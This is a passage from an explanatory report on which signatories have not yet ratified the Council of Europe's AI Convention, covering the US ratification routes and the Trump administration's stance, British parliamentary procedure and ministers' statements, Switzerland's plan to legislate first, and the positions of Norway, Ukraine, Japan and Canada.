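For now, the EU's only obligation to the other signatories is not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Companies in the EU are unlikely to notice when the full treaty binds the EU, because the AI Act applies to them regardless. Since the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, it will have to agree with the Committee of Ministers on how much to pay towards the Conference of the Parties.

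## The United States, the United Kingdom and other signatories that have not ratified

Nineteen signatories had not ratified the Convention by early December 2026, for very different reasons. The United States appears to have said nothing about the treaty since the change of president. British ministers support the treaty but will not give a date for ratification. Switzerland has decided to ratify but wants to change its law first, which will take years.

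### The two routes to ratification in the United States

The United States signed the convention in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, under President Joe Biden. Under Article II of the US Constitution, the president can send a treaty to the Senate, where two-thirds of the senators present must consent, or 67 if all 100 are present. The president may then ratify the treaty but does not have to.

The alternative is an executive agreement, which avoids the two-thirds vote in the Senate. It can rest on a law that Congress has already passed, on new approval by simple majorities in both houses, or on the president's own constitutional powers. The choice matters only inside the United States, because an executive agreement is equally binding under international law and would appear in the same column of the chart.

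The United States has joined earlier treaties both with Senate consent and by executive agreement. It signed the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention in 2001 and ratified it in 2006, after the Senate consented. In 2013 the Obama administration joined the Minamata Convention, a treaty on mercury pollution, by executive agreement, on the ground that existing US law allowed the country to comply.

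When the State Department chooses between a Senate-approved treaty and an executive agreement, it considers whether the agreement would affect the laws of individual states, whether it needs new legislation and how the country has handled similar agreements. For the AI Convention these considerations conflict. The major human rights treaties that the United States has joined went through the Senate, and AI rules could easily overlap with state law. But the Convention lets a country rely on existing law and, for private companies, on voluntary measures, so an administration could argue that it needs nothing new from Congress.

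There is no public sign that Joe Biden, who left office four and a half months after the United States signed the Convention, or his successor, Donald Trump, sent it to the Senate or approved it as an executive agreement. A later president could still do either. The United States ratified the Genocide Convention, for example, in 1988, 40 years after signing it.

### The Trump administration's position

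The Trump administration does not appear to have commented publicly on the Convention. Its wider record makes ratification unlikely while Trump is president. In February 2025 it refused to sign the declaration from an AI summit in Paris, and Vice President JD Vance warned that regulation could "kill a transformative industry", Gizmodo reported. In January 2026 the White House announced that the United States would leave 66 international organisations and treaties, including the main UN climate treaty, according to Telegraph.ng's *Trump withdraws US from key climate treaty*.

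None of this amounts to a US withdrawal from the AI Convention. The Paris declaration was a separate text, and the United Kingdom, which also declined to sign it, did not disown the Convention. On 23 October 2026, nine months after the White House announcement, the Dutch government's copy of the Council of Europe chart still listed the US signature and showed no US declaration or renunciation.

If the administration wanted to disown the signature, it would only need to write to the Secretary General that the United States does not intend to become a Party. This would end the country's obligation not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and Congress would not have to vote. The United States did this in 2002 with the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, which President Bill Clinton had signed in 2000, and in 2019 with the Arms Trade Treaty.

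The UN's charts still show both of those signatures, with the American letters in the notes. The Council of Europe would probably handle a similar letter the same way, so a reader would have to check the declarations and communications, as well as the date of signature, to see whether a country had changed its mind.

### What US ratification would add

US ratification would raise the total from two to three. The treaty would then need two more ratifications, both from Council of Europe member states, because the United States is not a member.

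American ratification would matter more for the treaty's coverage of AI developers, though how much would depend on what the United States declared about private companies. Article 3 lets states choose between applying the treaty's principles to companies and taking "other appropriate measures". Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour peer, told the House of Lords in October 2024 that states have this choice "at the insistence of the United States", according to Hansard (2024), the British Parliament's official record. If he is right, an American government would probably choose "other appropriate measures". He was wrong, though, to suggest that the choice extends to companies working for the state, which the treaty covers in full. The reservation for federal countries could narrow the American commitment further.

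### How the United Kingdom ratifies a treaty

Shabana Mahmood, then Lord Chancellor and justice secretary, signed for the United Kingdom on the same day as the United States. British ministers ratify treaties, but the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* requires them first to publish the text and lay a copy before Parliament. They must then wait 21 sitting days, during which either House can object. Parliament doesn't have to debate the treaty or vote on it.

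Only days when both Houses sit count towards the wait, so it usually lasts at least five weeks, and longer if it runs into a recess. A minister can extend it by up to 21 more sitting days.

According to UK Parliament's *Treaty*, if only the House of Lords objects, the government can still ratify after giving Parliament a statement of its reasons. If the House of Commons objects, such a statement starts another 21-day period in which the Commons can object again, so in principle it can keep blocking a treaty.

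This procedure doesn't change domestic law. A treaty has no direct effect in British courts, so the government normally passes any legislation it needs before it ratifies.

There is no sign that UK ministers have laid the AI Convention before Parliament. The government moved faster with the Council of Europe's convention on a claims commission for Ukraine, which it laid on 13 April 2026, less than four months after its adoption, according to UK Parliament's *Convention, adopted at The Hague on 16 December 2025* (2026). That treaty is an easier case because it sets up an international body and requires little of domestic regulators, but by December 2026 it had still been 27 months since the UK signed the AI Convention.

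### What British ministers have said

When Mahmood signed the treaty, the UK government promised that "existing laws and measures will be enhanced" once it had ratified the treaty and brought it into effect. The government also planned to work with regulators, local authorities and the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland (*UK signs first international treaty addressing risks of artificial intelligence*, 2024).

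Lord Vallance, a science minister, gave the clearest account of the process in October 2024. He said the government would bring the Convention forward "in the usual way", with wide consultation, but "it will not happen overnight". He also called the AI Bill that Labour had promised "a different proposition", which suggests ministers did not then plan to use that bill to implement the treaty.

Since then ministers have avoided giving a date. On 3 February 2026 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked when the UK would ratify. Lord Leong, replying for the government, listed the international bodies it works with (Hansard, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026).

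Three weeks later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights put the same question to Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI. Narayan saw "no significant obstacles" to implementing the Convention and blamed the delay on a "pretty extensive" programme of work, according to the transcript of the committee's *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026).

Clement-Jones asked again on 23 June and still got no date. The minister replied that the Convention gives states broad discretion over how to implement it, and that they can do so through regulators in each sector, as the UK already does (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

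The government has shifted its emphasis from improving the law to explaining why its current approach fits the treaty. If ministers are confident of that, they could lay the Convention before Parliament soon. Checking every regulator's rules against it may take a long time, even if nothing needs to change. But ministers have not set a date, which suggests that the treaty is also a low priority.

### Whether the UK needs a new law

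The answer depends largely on what the government decides about private companies. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the committee, pointed out to Narayan that the Human Rights Act applies only to public authorities. Narayan replied that equality law also binds private employers. Asked how the government would extend the Convention to all private companies, Narayan called the scope "still an open question".

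When a letting agency uses AI to reject tenants, existing law forbids it to discriminate by race or sex, and data protection law limits fully automated decisions. But someone who doesn't know that the agency used AI may never think to complain. The Convention's duty to give people information would help if the UK applied it to companies. Narayan could not say how many existing regulatory regimes require companies to disclose anything before they deploy a system.

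If the UK chose "other appropriate measures" instead, it could rely more on existing regulators and guidance. That would probably be the quickest way to ratify, and it would fit the policy that Baroness Lloyd, another minister, defended in the Lords on 4 June 2026. The government wants regulators to deal with most AI at the point of use, sector by sector. In January it asked 19 of them to publish plans for enabling safe innovation (Hansard, 2026).

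Lord Holmes of Richmond, the Conservative peer who opened that debate, asked what happens in a sector with no competent regulator. Such gaps are a problem for the Convention too, because the duty to address risks from companies isn't limited to sectors that already have a regulator. The sector-led approach could satisfy the treaty only if the government found and filled those gaps.

The UK's promised AI Bill might have filled some of these gaps. In July 2024 the government announced legislation for the developers of the most powerful models, but two years later it had not introduced a bill. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, from the governing Labour Party, complained in the June debate that ministers had dropped the policy for a weaker one. Others were glad to see less regulation. Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, argued that compliance costs would favour large companies over small ones.

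The Joint Committee on Human Rights also wants a bill. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, the committee called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and warned that people harmed by AI may have no redress. Rijo (2026) reported in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the committee wants the bill to give full effect to the Convention.

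Many of the committee's recommendations go further than the treaty. They include a new regulator, prior approval for high-risk systems, and bans on inferring people's emotions and on very powerful AI that could escape human control. The Convention asks states only to consider bans, does not require prior approval and lets states use existing regulators. The government could therefore reject most of the committee's plan and still ratify. Campaigners might reasonably worry that a quick ratification would let ministers claim success without improving anyone's protection, but tying the treaty to a large and disputed bill could delay ratification for years.

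The government's response was due by 14 November 2026, but it had not published one by 17 November. Narayan remains in charge of AI policy and has attended Cabinet since July, after a new prime minister took office. The promotion could help the Convention get government time, but Narayan's only known position on it dates from February.

British ratification would do more than American ratification to bring the treaty into force, because it would count towards the Council of Europe member states still needed. To ratify, the British government has to decide how it will treat companies, make any legal changes needed, lay the treaty before Parliament, and deposit its instrument of ratification with the compulsory declaration.

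### Switzerland's decision to change its law first

Switzerland has committed more firmly than the UK to ratifying the Convention but is still far from doing so. On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council, the country's government, decided to ratify it and make the necessary changes to Swiss law, according to the Swiss government's *AI regulation* (2025). Federal Councillor Albert Rösti signed the Convention in Strasbourg on 27 March.

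Switzerland has no general law on AI, so the government first studied what the Convention and the EU's AI Act require and how Swiss law compares. It decided to limit most changes to particular sectors, with general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection.

The Swiss justice ministry is now drafting the law with the foreign ministry and the communications office (OFCOM). The draft will cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. The government originally wanted it ready for public consultation by the end of 2026, but the consultation is now due in spring 2027, according to OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), updated on 28 October.

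The delay is only a few months, but the public will first see a draft more than two years after the decision to ratify. A Swiss consultation normally lasts at least three months. The government then revises the draft and sends it to Parliament, where both chambers must approve it. Opponents can force a referendum on a new federal law, or on a treaty that requires such a law, by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days. Ratification before 2028 looks very unlikely, and 2029 or later is plausible.

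In the meantime the government is encouraging voluntary measures. According to the Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026), participants at a meeting Rösti chaired in February 2026 supported starting with these because legislation usually takes several years. In October the communications office presented a survey of federal agencies' work on AI in their sectors and a guide to help companies write codes of conduct. Both may help with implementation, but the government still plans to pass the law.

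Switzerland could in theory ratify now and legislate later, since the Convention's duties don't apply until it enters into force. But other countries could meet the conditions for entry into force at any time, and Switzerland would then have only three or four months to legislate before the treaty bound it. A government that takes compliance seriously therefore has good reason to legislate first.

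### Norway, Ukraine, Japan and Canada

Canada has given the clearest sign of movement among these four. In April 2026, it told a Council of Europe committee that it was working to speed up ratification. Under a long-standing policy, the Canadian government puts a treaty before the House of Commons for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. Because Canada is a federation, it could use the one reservation the treaty permits.

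Norway has already declared that it will apply the Convention's principles to companies, which was one of the harder questions to settle. Much of the EU's single-market law applies in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein through the European Economic Area. If the AI Act applies there too, these three signatories will share the main law the EU is using to implement the Convention.

Oleksandr Borniakov, a vice minister of digital transformation, signed the convention for Ukraine in May 2025, according to the Council of Europe (2025). Ukraine's parliament would have to pass a law to ratify it. Because Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures" for companies, it may not need a general AI law before ratifying. Japan's cabinet needs the approval of the Diet, the national parliament, to conclude a treaty.

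### Which signatories appear closest

Moldova, Canada and Israel appear closest to ratifying, because all three told a committee in April that they were working towards it. This is weak evidence, since a government loses nothing by reporting progress, and none of the three had ratified by early December. A bill to approve the treaty in one of their parliaments would be much stronger evidence.

Even if all three ratified the Convention, it would still need one more Council of Europe member state to ratify it, because Canada and Israel are not members.

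The UK could be that state within a few months if it decided that existing law was enough, although ministers have said nothing to suggest they are about to. Switzerland is more likely to ratify eventually but is almost certainly too slow to be among the first five, unless the others also take years. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein are plausible candidates because of their links to EU law. A smaller member state could also act with little notice, as Bosnia and Herzegovina did.
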